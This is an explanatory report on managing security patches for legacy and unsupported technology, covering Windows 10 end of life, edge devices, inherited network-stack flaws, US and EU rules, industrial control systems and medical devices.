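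Neither StatCounter nor Lansweeper gives the share of Windows 10 machines that are enrolled for updates, and an enrolled machine has not yet reached end of life. Home users can get the updates until October 2027, and businesses can pay for them until October 2028. For now, most unprotected Windows 10 machines lack updates because nobody has enrolled them or paid, so a campaign to encourage enrolment could protect many of them cheaply. After those dates, the machines still in use will join the unpatched remainder unless Microsoft moves the deadline again.

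### Routers and firewalls

Unsupported routers and firewalls are harder to count than old PCs and more dangerous to neglect. They are edge devices, meaning they sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. A joint US and British fact sheet from February 2026, published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks, stay there and take sensitive data. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that attackers like these devices because they reach far into a network and connect to the systems that manage users' identities.

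There seems to be no public count of unsupported edge devices comparable to the Windows figures. StatCounter's method can't detect devices such as firewalls because people don't browse the web on them. Scans from the internet find many edge devices but often can't identify the firmware version, which an analyst needs to tell whether the maker still supports the device. Home and small-office routers are probably the worst documented, since most of their owners keep no inventory.

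### Flaws inherited from someone else's code

A product can have full support while a component inside it does not. An infusion pump's maker usually doesn't write the pump's networking software. It buys or copies a TCP/IP stack, which is a library that handles the basic rules of internet communication. Hundreds of other makers may use the same one. As with PHP, a fix to the library protects a product's owners only after the maker issues its own update, and some makers never do.

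The security company Forescout documented this in Project Memoria, an 18-month study that began in 2020 after Forescout worked with the firm JSOF on a set of flaws called Ripple20. Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria* reports 97 flaws, including those in Ripple20, across 14 of the 15 stacks examined. The stacks were almost two decades old on average. Their developers still maintained them, but many patches had not reached the devices that contained the code.

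One cause was silent patching, in which a developer fixes a flaw without publishing a description or obtaining a CVE. In 2016, Exodus Intelligence found a flaw in the IPnet stack that got a patch but no CVE. Forescout found the flaw again in 2020 and spent months, with help from a US coordination centre, persuading the stack's owner, Wind River, to assign a CVE. Once the flaw was public, device makers began to announce that it affected their products, including infusion pumps from BD, PLCs from Rockwell, controllers from ABB and gas turbines from Siemens.

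Patching flaws silently mainly kept device makers from learning that they had something to fix. Publishing a flaw can inform attackers, but they can also study a silent patch, and Forescout found that researchers kept rediscovering flaws fixed this way. Forescout expected that examining more stacks would produce many more CVEs, and in 2026 it studied networking software with AI.

The makers' responses were as much of a problem as the flaws. Forescout identified 422 companies whose devices might contain a vulnerable stack, but only 81 had issued a public statement by the end of the project. Of these, 41 said their products were unaffected, 36 confirmed they were affected and four were still investigating. Of the 36, ten said they would not provide patches and three were still working on them, which leaves 23 that had patched. Schneider Electric was the slowest of the 23. It published its patches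 for one group of flaws 308 days after the flaws became public.

Forescout reports that only 23 of 422 potentially affected makers, or 5.5 percent, had patched. That figure is harsh, because many of the 422 may have had nothing to patch. Among the makers that admitted to a problem, 64 percent had patched. But 341 of the 422 had made no public statement. If the same proportion of them were affected as among the makers that had determined whether they were affected, about 160 more companies had vulnerable products and had not publicly told their customers, though some may have told them privately.

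Counting public statements can also mislead a buyer. Siemens issued 12 advisories about Project Memoria's findings, and in 2020 it accounted for 31 percent of the US government's alerts on industrial control systems. Forescout sees this as a sign of a mature security programme and warns against concluding that Siemens devices are less secure. A buyer who preferred the maker with the fewest advisories might well choose one that never looks for vulnerabilities in its products.

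SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project* gives the researchers' estimate of roughly 3 billion vulnerable devices worldwide. Forescout observed about 250,000 in the networks it monitored, where 67 percent of organisations had at least one. The smaller figure counts devices actually observed, so it is the better guide to what an owner might find. The average was about 200 vulnerable devices per organisation and almost 500 in health care. A typical health care organisation had vulnerable devices from 12 makers, so its staff had to follow 12 patch schedules and installation procedures to fix what was basically one problem. Printers made up 34 percent of the vulnerable devices, internet phones 20 percent and infusion pumps 4 percent.

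### Lists of components

The usual proposal for finding inherited flaws is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product with their suppliers and versions. When someone publishes a flaw in a component, the products' owner can search the lists instead of waiting for each maker to investigate and reply. Forescout considered the lack of such lists one of the biggest obstacles to identifying vulnerable devices.

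Component lists work best for new products. The maker of a device that went on sale fifteen years ago may have no list and may no longer know which components it used. A list can stop at the top level, naming a wireless module but not the networking library inside it. It also describes only one version of the firmware, so each update needs a new list. False alarms are common because a product may contain a flawed component but never use the faulty function.

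Silent patching hides flaws even from owners with a complete list of their devices and components. In 2019, a hospital could have recorded every BD infusion pump it had, confirmed that BD still supported them, and obtained a component list naming IPnet. If it had then searched the public databases for IPnet's flaws, it would still have missed this one, because the flaw had no CVE until Forescout asked for one.

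The gaps also compound. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a factory has 1,000 devices and its inventory includes 90 percent of them. The factory has the right support date for 95 percent of the inventoried devices, and component lists for 40 percent of the devices with right dates. It can then check 342 devices fully. If 10 percent of those were unsupported, that percentage would not be a reliable estimate for the other 658, which are likely to be older and more obscure.

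### What an owner can do about an unsupported product

Replacement is the only choice that gives the owner a supported product for years to come. The owner has to pay for equipment, installation and retraining, and often has to stop work during the change. *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (James, 2026) notes that the extension came as a memory shortage was pushing up PC prices, and WinFuture reports that PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20 percent lower than a year before. Many older PCs don't meet Windows 11's hardware requirements, so their owners have to buy a new machine to upgrade. A new device may also contain the same old networking library, and support for the device will eventually end too.

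A cheaper option in the short run is to buy extended support, if the supplier sells it. The owner keeps the machine and installs patches as before. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) reports that staying on Windows 10 gets more expensive each year, and links the recent wave of migration mainly to that cost. Owners who can't migrate have to pay the rising price or do without patches. For a hospital whose scanner needs Windows 10, extended support makes sense if it lasts until the scanner is replaced. Otherwise the hospital pays for support and still faces the same decision in 2028. The updates also cover only Windows, not the scanner maker's program running on it.

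When the original supplier will not help at any price, someone else may write the patch. With open-source software, a contractor can adapt a fix from the current version to an abandoned one. For widely used closed products, a few companies sell small patches, usually for the flaws they consider most dangerous. The owner pays a subscription and has to trust a second company with deep access to the machine. Such patches are much less practical for embedded devices, many of which accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. Changing a certified product without its maker's approval may also invalidate the certificate or the warranty. AI may well make these patches cheaper to write, but somebody still has to test them on the product and take responsibility if it fails.

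An owner can also disconnect the product. CISA ordered US civilian agencies to do this in an emergency directive about two flaws in Cisco firewalls, one of which let attackers run code remotely. Agencies had to find all their devices of the affected types, check them for signs of a break-in, upgrade those that would stay in service and disconnect those past their support date. Disconnection is quick and needs nothing from the supplier, but the owner loses whatever the device did. If a firewall filters traffic for a whole office, for example, unplugging it without a replacement cuts off the office's connection. The owner can instead keep a machine running and isolate it from most of the network, but this compromise has its own difficulties.

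The last option is to accept the risk and keep using the system. This costs nothing at first and can be reasonable for something like an old label printer that handles no sensitive data and can't reach anything important. Some companies in Lansweeper's data knowingly keep Windows 10 machines in isolated networks on this basis. But a decision made in 2023 was based on how hard it was then to find and use flaws in obscure products, and few owners review it as that changes. The risk also extends to other people, because an attacker who controls an abandoned router can use it to attack them. The router's owner may never notice, and has little reason to pay for a new one.

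### The US directive on edge devices

Governments can change these incentives by making unsupported products illegal to keep or sell. In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. If a supported version of a device's software existed, agencies had to update to it immediately unless the update would disrupt a critical function. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the directive also applies to network hardware that contractors manage for the agencies and to services they host for them.

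The other deadlines run from the date of publication. Agencies have three months (until May 2026) to complete an inventory based on CISA's list of unsupported devices, a year (until February 2027) to replace devices already past their support date, and 18 months (until August 2027) to remove the rest, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Further duties to manage equipment over its lifetime extend the schedule to 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

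As of early December 2026, only the inventory deadline has passed, and CISA does not appear to have published how many agencies met it or how many devices they found. Without those numbers, it is too early to judge whether the directive has worked. Its design is sensible because it starts with an inventory, allows time for purchasing and targets the machines that attackers can reach most easily.

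It leaves out most of the world's unsupported edge devices. It does not bind the military, state and local governments, hospitals, utilities or private companies, although any of them could copy it. Inside the agencies, it does not cover old PCs, printers or PLCs behind the network's edge. The first inventory could also miss a device from an obscure maker if CISA has not listed it.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

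The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products that contain software to handle vulnerabilities in them throughout a stated support period. *Support period*, a guide to the Act, gives the minimum as five years, or the expected time of use if that is shorter. Manufacturers must consider how long users can reasonably expect to use the product, so five years should be too short for a machine that normally runs for twenty. However, the text of the Act, which Prighter reproduces, also lets manufacturers take into account how long competitors support similar products and how long their own suppliers support the main components. A manufacturer that wants a short support period can therefore cite competitors or suppliers that offer one.

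These duties begin on 11 December 2027, so nobody can measure compliance with them yet. The European Commission's first guidance on the Act is dated 27 July 2026. The Act will also require manufacturers to list at least the top-level components, but it will not require them to publish the list, so an owner may still have to ask for it.

*Shift Happens*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, explains that any unit first placed on the EU market on or after the Act's starting date must comply, even if the same model has been on sale for years. Manufacturers will therefore have to either support an old design or stop selling it there, which is probably the Act's strongest effect on legacy products.

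Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Legacy Products* (2026) notes that the Act generally does not apply in full to products already on the market before December 2027. A substantial modification after that date can bring an older product under the full rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, including in older products, but the reporting duty does not require them to patch those products. The Act does not cover medical devices and cars because they have their own EU rules.

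Shops may also keep selling units already on the market after their support has expired, according to Sorena AI, which cites the Commission's answers to common questions. A router that its maker first supplied in January 2028 with five years of support could sit in a warehouse and reach a customer in February 2033, after that support had ended.

How much long-lived equipment has guaranteed support depends mainly on how far manufacturers go beyond the five-year minimum. Suppose a factory replaces its controllers evenly over a 20-year cycle. In December 2032, five years after the duties begin, three quarters of its controllers will have been bought before the Act applied. If manufacturers offer only five years of support, no more than a quarter of the controllers will ever have guaranteed support at once. With ten years of support, the share would eventually reach half.

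## Deciding whether to patch an industrial control system

The owner of a factory, waterworks or power station may leave a patch uninstalled for months or years, even when the manufacturer issues it promptly. Installing a patch usually means restarting a machine, which can stop a pump, spoil a batch or trip a safety system. Whether the delay is reasonable depends on which machine has the flaw, what the patch would prevent, and how long the owner plans to wait.

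### What a restart stops

A small waterworks, for example, might fill a storage tank and add chlorine to the water. A sensor measures the water level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensor many times a second and switches the pumps on and off. A separate safety controller is there only to shut everything down if the tank is about to overflow or the chlorine level gets too high. Staff watch the process and change its settings from an operator screen, usually an ordinary Windows PC. A server stores the readings and passes summaries to the office network, where other staff handle bills and email.

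| Part | What happens while it restarts |
|---|---|
| Level sensor | The PLC has no reading for a few seconds, and either keeps the last one or stops the pumps |
| PLC | The pumps go to a preset state, usually off, and staff may have to restart the process in a fixed order |
| Safety controller | The plant normally has to stop, because nothing would prevent an overflow |
| Operator screen | Pumping continues, but nobody can see alarms or change settings from the control room |
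| Records server | Pumping continues, with a gap in the records that a regulator may ask about |
| Office computers | Pumping continues |

The owner can patch the office computers every week. If the plant has two operator screens, staff can patch one while using the other. The PLC and the safety controller are harder to patch. Manufacturers sell paired controllers, in which one can take over from the other, but these cost more and small plants rarely have them.

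### From the advisory to the installed patch

The process normally starts with an advisory, a notice that certain products have a flaw. CISA (2026) released ten advisories on industrial control systems on 3 September alone, at least two of them updates to earlier ones. To find out whether any of them applies to the plant, an engineer has to confirm the equipment's exact model and firmware version, sometimes by opening the cabinet, and check whether the plant uses the faulty function.

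The owner then checks whether the control supplier has approved the patch. The operator screen runs Windows, and a Windows patch can break the control software, so the supplier tests each patch and tells customers which ones are safe. An owner who installs a patch without approval may lose the supplier's support. For a PLC, the supplier has to produce the new firmware.

The engineer then tests the patch, ideally on a spare controller of the same model that runs a copy of the plant's program, though many small plants have no spare. Even a good test bench lacks the plant's pumps and worn valves, so some problems appear only in the plant.

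Once the patch has passed testing, operators wait for a planned shutdown to install it. A waterworks with a full tank can stop its pumps for an hour, but a refinery may run for several years between major shutdowns. The guidance in NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a security standard for the North American power grid, notes that operators may limit or refuse changes during high demand or threatening weather.

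On the day of the patch, the engineer saves the controller's program and settings, loads the new firmware and restores the program. A power cut or a wrong file at this point can leave the controller unusable. A patch that resets one setting could also disable a safety function without any visible sign, so staff test the safety functions by triggering them before the plant restarts. For example, they simulate a high water level and confirm that the pumps stop.

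The owner also needs to be able to undo the patch if the plant malfunctions, which requires the old firmware, the saved program, and enough time left in the shutdown to reinstall both. Some controllers can't be returned to older firmware after an update, and then the only way to undo the patch is to swap in a spare that still has the old version.

Good averages for these steps are hard to find, but an example shows which ones add the most delay. The libIEC61850 fix took 76 days to reach a release. Suppose a supplier then needs 90 days to build and approve its own update, and the plant needs 30 days to test it, for a total of 196 days. If the plant shuts down once a year and patches become ready at random times, the average wait for a shutdown adds half a year, bringing the total to about 379 days. If the plant has just restarted when the patch is ready, the total is 561 days.

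If AI eliminated the first 76 days, the average would fall to about 303 days. A second shutdown each year would reduce it to about 287, even without AI. To benefit from faster fixes, plants therefore need more opportunities to install them, and each one reduces production.

### How long the equipment lasts

Industrial equipment often outlives the support for its software. *The challenges of upgrading legacy control systems* (Food Safety Magazine, 2018) lists systems that readers might still have in their factories, including a cookie oven's recipe system running on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014, and production data on PC-DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. It warns that the old motherboard will eventually fail and leave the factory without a system.

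Big control-system upgrades happen mainly because components become obsolete, above all the main processor, according to Control Design, a trade magazine for machine builders. Security rarely prompts a replacement, and an owner who can still buy spare parts has little reason to replace a controller that works.

These examples do not establish an average service life or patch interval. Many surveys on industrial security are run by security companies and training organisations that sell to the people they survey. One of these companies, Dragos, sorts industrial flaws into three groups: those owners should deal with now, those that can wait for the next opportunity, and those that will probably never need a patch. In its annual reviews from the early 2020s, only a few percent were in the first group. This figure is reassuring because Dragos might be expected to exaggerate the danger, but the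 company also sells advice on which flaws belong in that group.

Some owners cannot choose to patch because the manufacturer does not provide a patch. In 2026, Automated Logic reported three flaws in the server software for WebCTRL, its system for managing heating and ventilation in commercial buildings. BeyondMachines' *Multiple Flaws Reported in Automated Logic WebCTRL Premium Server* notes that the old 7.x versions will not get an update, so their owners have to upgrade or isolate the system. Some manufacturers in Project Memoria also refused to provide patches.

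### Controllers that obey any command

Many controllers have a weakness that ordinary patches don't remove. Controllers exchange messages using industrial protocols, and engineers designed the older ones for closed networks where every device belonged to the plant. A controller using one of these protocols will start pump 2 when a message tells it to, without checking who sent the message. Security researchers call such products insecure by design. An attacker who can reach the controller over the network doesn't need a software flaw, because the controller will carry out the attacker's commands as it would an operator's.

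Suppose a new patch fixes a flaw that lets an intruder crash the waterworks' PLC. An intruder on the same network could already stop the pumps with a normal command, so after months of approval and testing the plant would be only slightly safer.

Patching the PLC still has some value, because an exploit may let an attacker do things that ordinary commands can't, such as replacing the firmware or using the controller to reach equipment behind it. But using an exploit is also harder than sending commands. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Experiment* that when researchers used AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC model to another, the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ruined a controller. The waterworks would probably gain more from patching the machines between the internet and the PLC, such as the firewall and the operator screen, since an intruder has to get past those first.

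The best-known catalogue of insecure designs is OT:ICEFALL, which Forescout published in 2022 and which grew to 61 vulnerabilities in more than 100 products from 13 manufacturers. A retrospective on the project, *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023), found that adding security features had not solved the problem. Many of the features were themselves broken. In one Siemens product, for example, the program on the operator's computer checked the password by default, but the system behind it did not. Siemens later changed the default, but some customers kept the old method because it worked better with their company-wide logins.

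Some of the products with broken features had security certificates. Wetzels and Hassanien reasonably worried that certificates would make owners less careful about other protection. An owner who trusts a controller's faulty password check may do less to keep strangers off its network than one who knows that the controller accepts any command.

Manufacturers have made improvements since 2022, but owners don't get them automatically. Schneider Electric's power meters used to send the username and password unencrypted with every message. The company added an encrypted connection, which Wetzels and Hassanien considered a step towards secure design, although they had not examined it in detail. The encrypted connection is off by default. To use it, a factory has to install new firmware on the meters, update the software that connects to them, load digital certificates and switch the feature on.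 If a factory only installs the firmware, its records will list the meters as patched, but they will still send passwords unencrypted.

Some newly reported flaws still involve unencrypted traffic. In the most serious of the WebCTRL flaws that BeyondMachines describes, the server sends service information unencrypted.

Official advice reflects the limits of patching. After Iran-linked groups attacked controllers made by Rockwell Automation, CISA told operators to take the devices off the public internet and check their traffic, according to Particle.news' *CISA Orders Immediate Protections as Iran-Linked Hackers Target Internet-Facing Industrial Controllers*. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 5,219 exposed Rockwell devices worldwide, about 3,900 of them in the United States. Many were on mobile phone networks, which suggests that contractors or owners had fitted modems at remote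 sites for convenience.

Attackers used to need specialist knowledge of industrial equipment and its obscure protocols to communicate with controllers, which gave these systems some protection. That protection is weakening. Forkast reports that a US government advisory of August 2026 described attackers using AI to write scripts for communicating with controllers.

### Four old flaws in EPICS

In a case from October 2026, AI examined software that few security researchers had studied. The software, EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), is open source, and about 90 projects and facilities use it to run equipment such as particle accelerators and fusion experiments. *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA disclosed four flaws in EPICS Base, the core of the software.

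Causal Security's AI system, Cipher, found and verified the four flaws in three hours and 49 minutes, according to Al Bayan's *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات في أنظمة* (2026). The worst has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and could, in some conditions, let an attacker run code on the control system remotely. The other three could crash programs or reveal parts of their memory. Causal Security's co-founder, Shubham Raj, said that Cipher had no prior knowledge of the software and carried out the first stage without human help. Someone then gave it a single instruction that allowed deeper tests in a safe environment.

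The claim that Cipher needed little help comes from its developer, but the flaws are real, and the EPICS developers fixed them in version 7.0.11. Nobody has reported an attack. An attacker would first have to reach the control network, and the damage would depend on the site. Al Bayan suggests that an attack would likely halt an experiment or lose measurements, and that an attacker who could run code might also interfere with the equipment itself.

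*AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says the flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. They may have lasted this long because nobody had looked hard, rather than because they were difficult to find. Krell explains that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and produce only a handful of CVEs, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on well-known products. This neglect helped protect obscure industrial software, but an AI system that can learn a new program in an afternoon removes much of that protection.

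Krell also says facilities freeze their installations for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. Krell's company sells security testing, but EPICS users describe the same habit. In December 2015, Jiro Fujita, who worked on the STAR experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, asked other users for advice on upgrading from old versions. Some of STAR's controllers still ran EPICS 3.12, and Fujita called them "basically frozen systems" that nobody had changed for several years. In *migration from old EPICS Base*, Hartman (2015) replied that the website that had hosted some of the code was gone and offered to look for a copy.

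Upgrading a frozen system takes more work than installing a patch. Users moving from version 3.13 of EPICS have to edit each application's build files, delete some files and replace others, according to a guide from Argonne National Laboratory, which hosts the project's website. If the driver for an old circuit board was available only on a website that no longer exists, someone has to find a copy or write a new driver before the upgrade can begin.

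Long shutdowns give facilities a chance to replace old hardware. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne, one research group used a shutdown that began in April 2023 to replace the old controllers on four beamlines, the stations where scientists use the X-rays. *Converting the GSECARS APS Beamlines from VME* (EPICS Collaboration Meeting, 2025) describes how the group removed seven racks of ageing circuit boards and installed new equipment, including 52 motor controllers. It gives the cost and obsolescence of the old hardware, for which many replacement parts no longer existed, as reasons for the change. A facility that finished such a project shortly before October 2026 was well placed to install version 7.0.11, while one that had postponed it now has to do the whole migration to get the same fix.

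Even then, a weakness in the design remains. Krell points out that Channel Access, one of the two EPICS protocols, grants permissions based on the identity of the user and computer, without cryptographic proof of either. Version 7.0.11 corrects the four flaws, but someone on the control network who can impersonate an authorised user may still be able to change settings. Krell therefore recommends allowing only authorised machines to reach the controllers.

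### The US power-grid rule

In most industries, the owner of an industrial control system decides whether to consider a patch at all. The North American power grid is an exception, because CIP-007-6, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires companies to make a documented decision about each security patch.

A company has to check at least once every 35 days whether the sources it monitors have released patches that apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of completing the check, it has to install each applicable patch, or write or revise a dated plan for mitigating the vulnerability. If a patch comes out just after one check, the company therefore has up to about 70 days to install it or write a plan.

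The plan can run for much longer. NERC's guidance sets no maximum time, and the deadline can be an event, such as the next planned outage of at least two days. A manager at the company can approve an extension. The guidance describes the aim as knowing about and managing vulnerabilities, and says this is not an "install every security patch" requirement.

Alrich (2017), a consultant who writes about the grid standards, asked an auditor whether a company's plan could simply explain why it couldn't install a patch yet and say when it would. The auditor replied that the company must also document how it will address the vulnerability. For example, it might switch off the affected service, which NERC points out can deal with several flaws at once.

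The rule has large gaps for legacy equipment. A company does not have to name a patch source for a device whose software nobody can update, or whose manufacturer no longer exists. *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, notes that the patching requirement covers only vulnerabilities a company learns of through a patch. A flaw that will never have a patch does not trigger the rule's deadlines. ReliabilityFirst's adviser still recommended that companies look for all their vulnerabilities.

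If a patch needs the control supplier's approval, the company may name that supplier as its patch source, and the first 35 days then begin only after the supplier has spent months testing the patch. Companies with only low-impact systems are exempt, as are nuclear plant systems under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own security rules.

Companies complain about the work. An article on Energy Central, a power industry website, questions whether a company needs to check every version of every product for patches every 35 days, whatever the risk. This criticism has become stronger as AI increases the number of patches, because staff who spend time recording trivial patches have less time for the few that matter. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, claims that CIP-007 is the most frequently violated NERC standard every year. But a violation can be a missing document as well as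 a missing patch, so the number of violations is a poor measure of how secure the grid is.

NERC has written CIP-007-7 to succeed CIP-007-6, but guidance for 2026 from the grid's regional body in Texas still uses the older version. *Security Patch Management* (Rosemond) sets out the same 35-day checks.

US water utilities and most factories have no comparable federal duty to assess each patch. In April 2026, US agencies described a campaign by Iranian-affiliated attackers against water utilities in 12 states. Forkast reports that the attackers altered what control-room displays showed. A patching rule might not have stopped them, since an attacker who can reach an exposed controller may not need an unpatched flaw. A rule requiring utilities to list and disconnect their exposed controllers would have addressed the problem more directly. The main benefit water utilities could take from CIP-007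 is its requirement that somebody decide, in writing, what to do about a known weakness.

### When waiting is the safer choice

Plant operators argue that leaving a patch uninstalled can be safer than installing it. NERC's guidance acknowledges that not installing a patch is sometimes better for reliability. CISA urges owners to protect their systems, but also reminds them to analyse the impact before deploying any defence, as in *ICSA-26-036-03* (2026).

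Stopping a plant to install a patch is certain to cost money, while an attack may never come. Shutdowns and start-ups are also risky because staff operate equipment outside its normal range. A faulty patch can affect every identical controller in the plant at once. Patches can also fail to fix the flaw. Wetzels and Hassanien found that manufacturers of industrial equipment often released poor patches, some of which were incomplete and led researchers to new vulnerabilities.

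A rough calculation helps to separate good reasons for waiting from bad ones. Suppose the next planned shutdown is six months away, and the owner has to choose between stopping the plant now and waiting until then. Stopping now is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that an attacker gets to the controller and tries to misuse it during those six months, r is the share of such attacks that the patch would prevent, L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the extra cost of patching now, including lost production and the added risk of a hurried installation.

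In an invented example, C is $60,000, L is $4 million and p is 2 percent. If the controller checks who sends it commands, and the patch closes the only practical way round that check, r might be 0.9. The patch then prevents an expected loss of $72,000, which is more than C, so the owner should stop the plant to install it. If the controller obeys any command, r might be only 0.1. The patch then prevents an expected loss of only $8,000, so the owner should wait. In this second case, keeping attackers away from the controller is much more valuable than patching it. Reducing p from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would save an expected $60,000 without touching the controller.

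AI mainly increases p by making it easier to find flaws and communicate with controllers. For the controller that obeys any command, p would have to rise from 2 percent to 15 percent before an early shutdown became worthwhile. The operators' argument is therefore fairly strong for the oldest and least secure controllers, but weak for newer ones, where a patch restores effective protection. It is weakest for operator screens and firewalls, which cost little to restart and give attackers a route to everything else.

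The calculation also depends on whose losses the owner counts. If an attack would cost the waterworks $4 million and the town it supplies another $40 million, counting the town's losses raises the expected benefit of patching the insecure controller now from $8,000 to $88,000, which is enough to justify the early shutdown. A company that counts only its own losses would still wait. This is a good argument for regulating essential services, even where the operators know their plants better than any regulator.

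The calculation does not support waiting forever either. It compares patching now with patching at the next shutdown, when most of C disappears because the plant has stopped anyway. Owners who don't patch at that shutdown need another reason, such as the lack of a tested patch. Disconnection from the internet is not enough by itself. NERC requires patch management even for standalone systems, because someone can bring in malicious code by accident or on purpose, such as on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop.

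The operators' claim that patches often cause trouble is hard to check because companies rarely disclose failed updates, and there seems to be no public count of how often industrial patches cause outages. Engineers remember the outages they have lived through but have no such experience of flaws that nobody has attacked yet, so operators may overestimate C and underestimate p. Regulators could improve these decisions cheaply by collecting anonymous reports of failed patches.

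Many patches are postponed without any calculation. Agarwal writes that "waiting on vendor" describes a situation rather than a decision, and recommends giving every unpatched flaw a named owner and a date for deciding what to do. If a controller's patch has been postponed since before 2026, the owner should also re-estimate p.

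## Deciding whether to patch a medical device

Hospitals postpone patches for some of the same reasons factories do, such as testing and downtime. But a hospital usually has less control over its equipment's software, and it has to care for the patients who need the machine in the meantime.

The difficulty varies with the device. An infusion pump is a bedside machine that delivers a drug at a set rate, and a large hospital may own hundreds of the same model. A CT scanner combines X-ray images from many angles into a picture of the inside of the body. Staff operate it from a computer that often runs Windows, and a small hospital may have only one scanner.

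### A pump and a scanner

Suppose researchers find a flaw in each device. An attacker on the hospital's network could change the dose on the pump or run code on the scanner's Windows computer.

The hospital owns both machines, but it rarely patches them alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in a fact sheet that hospitals may need to patch or change devices, and advises them to work closely with the manufacturer. Hospitals seldom have the technical staff to manage device software on their own, according to DiMe, a digital medicine society. A hospital that installs an unapproved patch may also lose the manufacturer's support, as a factory may.

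The manufacturer has to validate each change, even to software another company wrote, by testing that the device still does what its users need. If Microsoft patches Windows, the scanner's manufacturer is responsible for checking that the scanner works safely with the patch. It would test the radiation dose, the images and their transfer to the hospital's archive. The pump's manufacturer would test the flow rate, the alarms and the switch to battery power.

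Some pumps can receive the new firmware over the wireless network, but nobody should restart a pump while it is delivering a drug. Where wireless updates aren't possible, a technician has to find each pump, take it off the ward, update it, test it and bring it back. In a hypothetical hospital with 600 pumps, at 20 minutes each, this would take 200 hours. Two technicians who could each spare 20 hours a week would need five weeks, plus the time they spent looking for pumps. If the hospital has enough spare pumps, patients will hardly notice the work.

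The manufacturer's engineer usually updates the scanner, remotely or on a visit. If the work takes two hours and the hospital scans three patients an hour, staff have to move six appointments. If the hospital has only one scanner, a patient with a suspected stroke who arrives during those two hours has to go to another hospital. A failed update could put the scanner out of use for days.

The hospital should therefore start on the pumps at once, because the flaw affects the dose and each swap causes little disruption. It should begin with the wards that give the most dangerous drugs. The scanner could reasonably wait a few days for a quiet night when an engineer is available and a neighbouring hospital can take emergencies, but waiting for the annual service would be much harder to justify.

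### When the FDA has to review a patch

The FDA says manufacturers can always update a medical device for cybersecurity, and that it "does not typically need to review" changes they make solely for that purpose. It lists as a myth the common belief that every security patch needs new regulatory approval. Indiana University also addresses this belief on its information security pages, saying that updates may need internal validation and approval but not FDA approval.

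Under the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), a manufacturer deciding whether to patch a flaw estimates how easily an attacker could use it and how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from inconvenience to death. The manufacturer must then classify the risk of patient harm as controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled. Exposure of private data does not count as patient harm under the guidance. In one of its examples, a flaw lets strangers read but not change patient records in a laboratory analyser's database, so the risk is controlled.

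A fix for a controlled risk is a routine update. The manufacturer can typically release it without prior review and generally does not have to report it as a correction, although makers of some high-risk devices include such changes in an annual report.

The pump's flaw would probably be an uncontrolled risk, since an attacker could change the dose. The manufacturer would normally have to report it to the FDA. But the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm, the manufacturer belongs to a group that shares information about threats, and it meets two deadlines. It must warn customers and suggest interim protections within 30 days of learning of the flaw, and distribute a validated fix within 60. The policy therefore rewards a fast patch for the most dangerous flaws. A manufacturer that leaves an uncontrolled risk in place may be breaking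 the law.

The belief is more accurate for larger changes. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA warns that a change such as a different operating system might significantly affect how a device works, so the manufacturer has to consider whether the change needs a new review. More recent FDA guidance, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, also lists changes to encryption or authentication, new connections, and new ways of delivering updates.

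Old medical devices often need changes that may require a regulatory review. A manufacturer can fix one flaw in a scanner that runs Windows 7 without asking the regulator first, but moving the scanner to a version of Windows that still gets patches may require a review. Regulation is a poor reason to leave a known flaw unpatched, though it may partly explain why manufacturers so rarely modernise old devices.

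### What slows patches

Validation causes some of the delay. A manufacturer may have sold one pump in several hardware versions over ten years, and it has to test the patch on each version. If the flaw is in a third-party component, such as DCMTK, the manufacturer first has to wait for the component's developers to fix it.

Sometimes a software patch isn't enough because the hardware also has to change. In December 2021, Fresenius Kabi released new software versions for its Agilia Connect infusion system after researchers found flaws in it. About 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, and hospitals had to rely on temporary protections until replacements arrived. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a journal article about heart-lung machines, notes that older and smaller devices often lack the battery life or processing power for encryption.

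The same article attributes much of the weakness to a lack of money. US hospitals generally run on margins of 1 to 3 percent, and they compete for scarce security specialists with companies that pay more. A hospital with revenue of $50 million and a 2 percent margin has $1 million left each year. A new CT scanner can cost that much, so replacing one that still takes good pictures could take the whole surplus.

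Manufacturers earn nothing directly from patching a model they stopped selling years ago, and an owner who gives up on it may buy a new one. Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers gives them a reason to patch, but probably a weaker one for a small supplier with few competitors.

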